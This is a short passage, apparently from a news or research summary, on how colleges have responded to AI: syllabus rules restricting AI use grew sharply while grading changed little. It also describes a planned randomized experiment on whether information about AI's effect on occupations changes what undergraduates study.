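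Enrolment figures also don't capture any learning that students lose by letting AI do their coursework. Colleges have responded mainly with new rules. Light examined about 1.1 million syllabuses and found that fewer than 1% mentioned AI tools before autumn 2022, compared with more than half by autumn 2025. Most of these rules restrict AI use. Teachers made much smaller changes to what they grade. The weight they give to essays fell by only 11% of its earlier level, and the weight on in-person participation and presentations rose slightly.

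An experiment now under way should help show whether news about AI changes what people study. *Adapting to AI* (Chuan, 2026) describes a plan to give about 1,500 undergraduates detailed information on how AI affects different occupations, and to give another 1,500 similar materials without that information. The researchers will then follow both groups' courses, majors and later jobs. Because students are assigned to the groups at random, loan rules, interest rates and the end of the computing boom should affect both groups equally.
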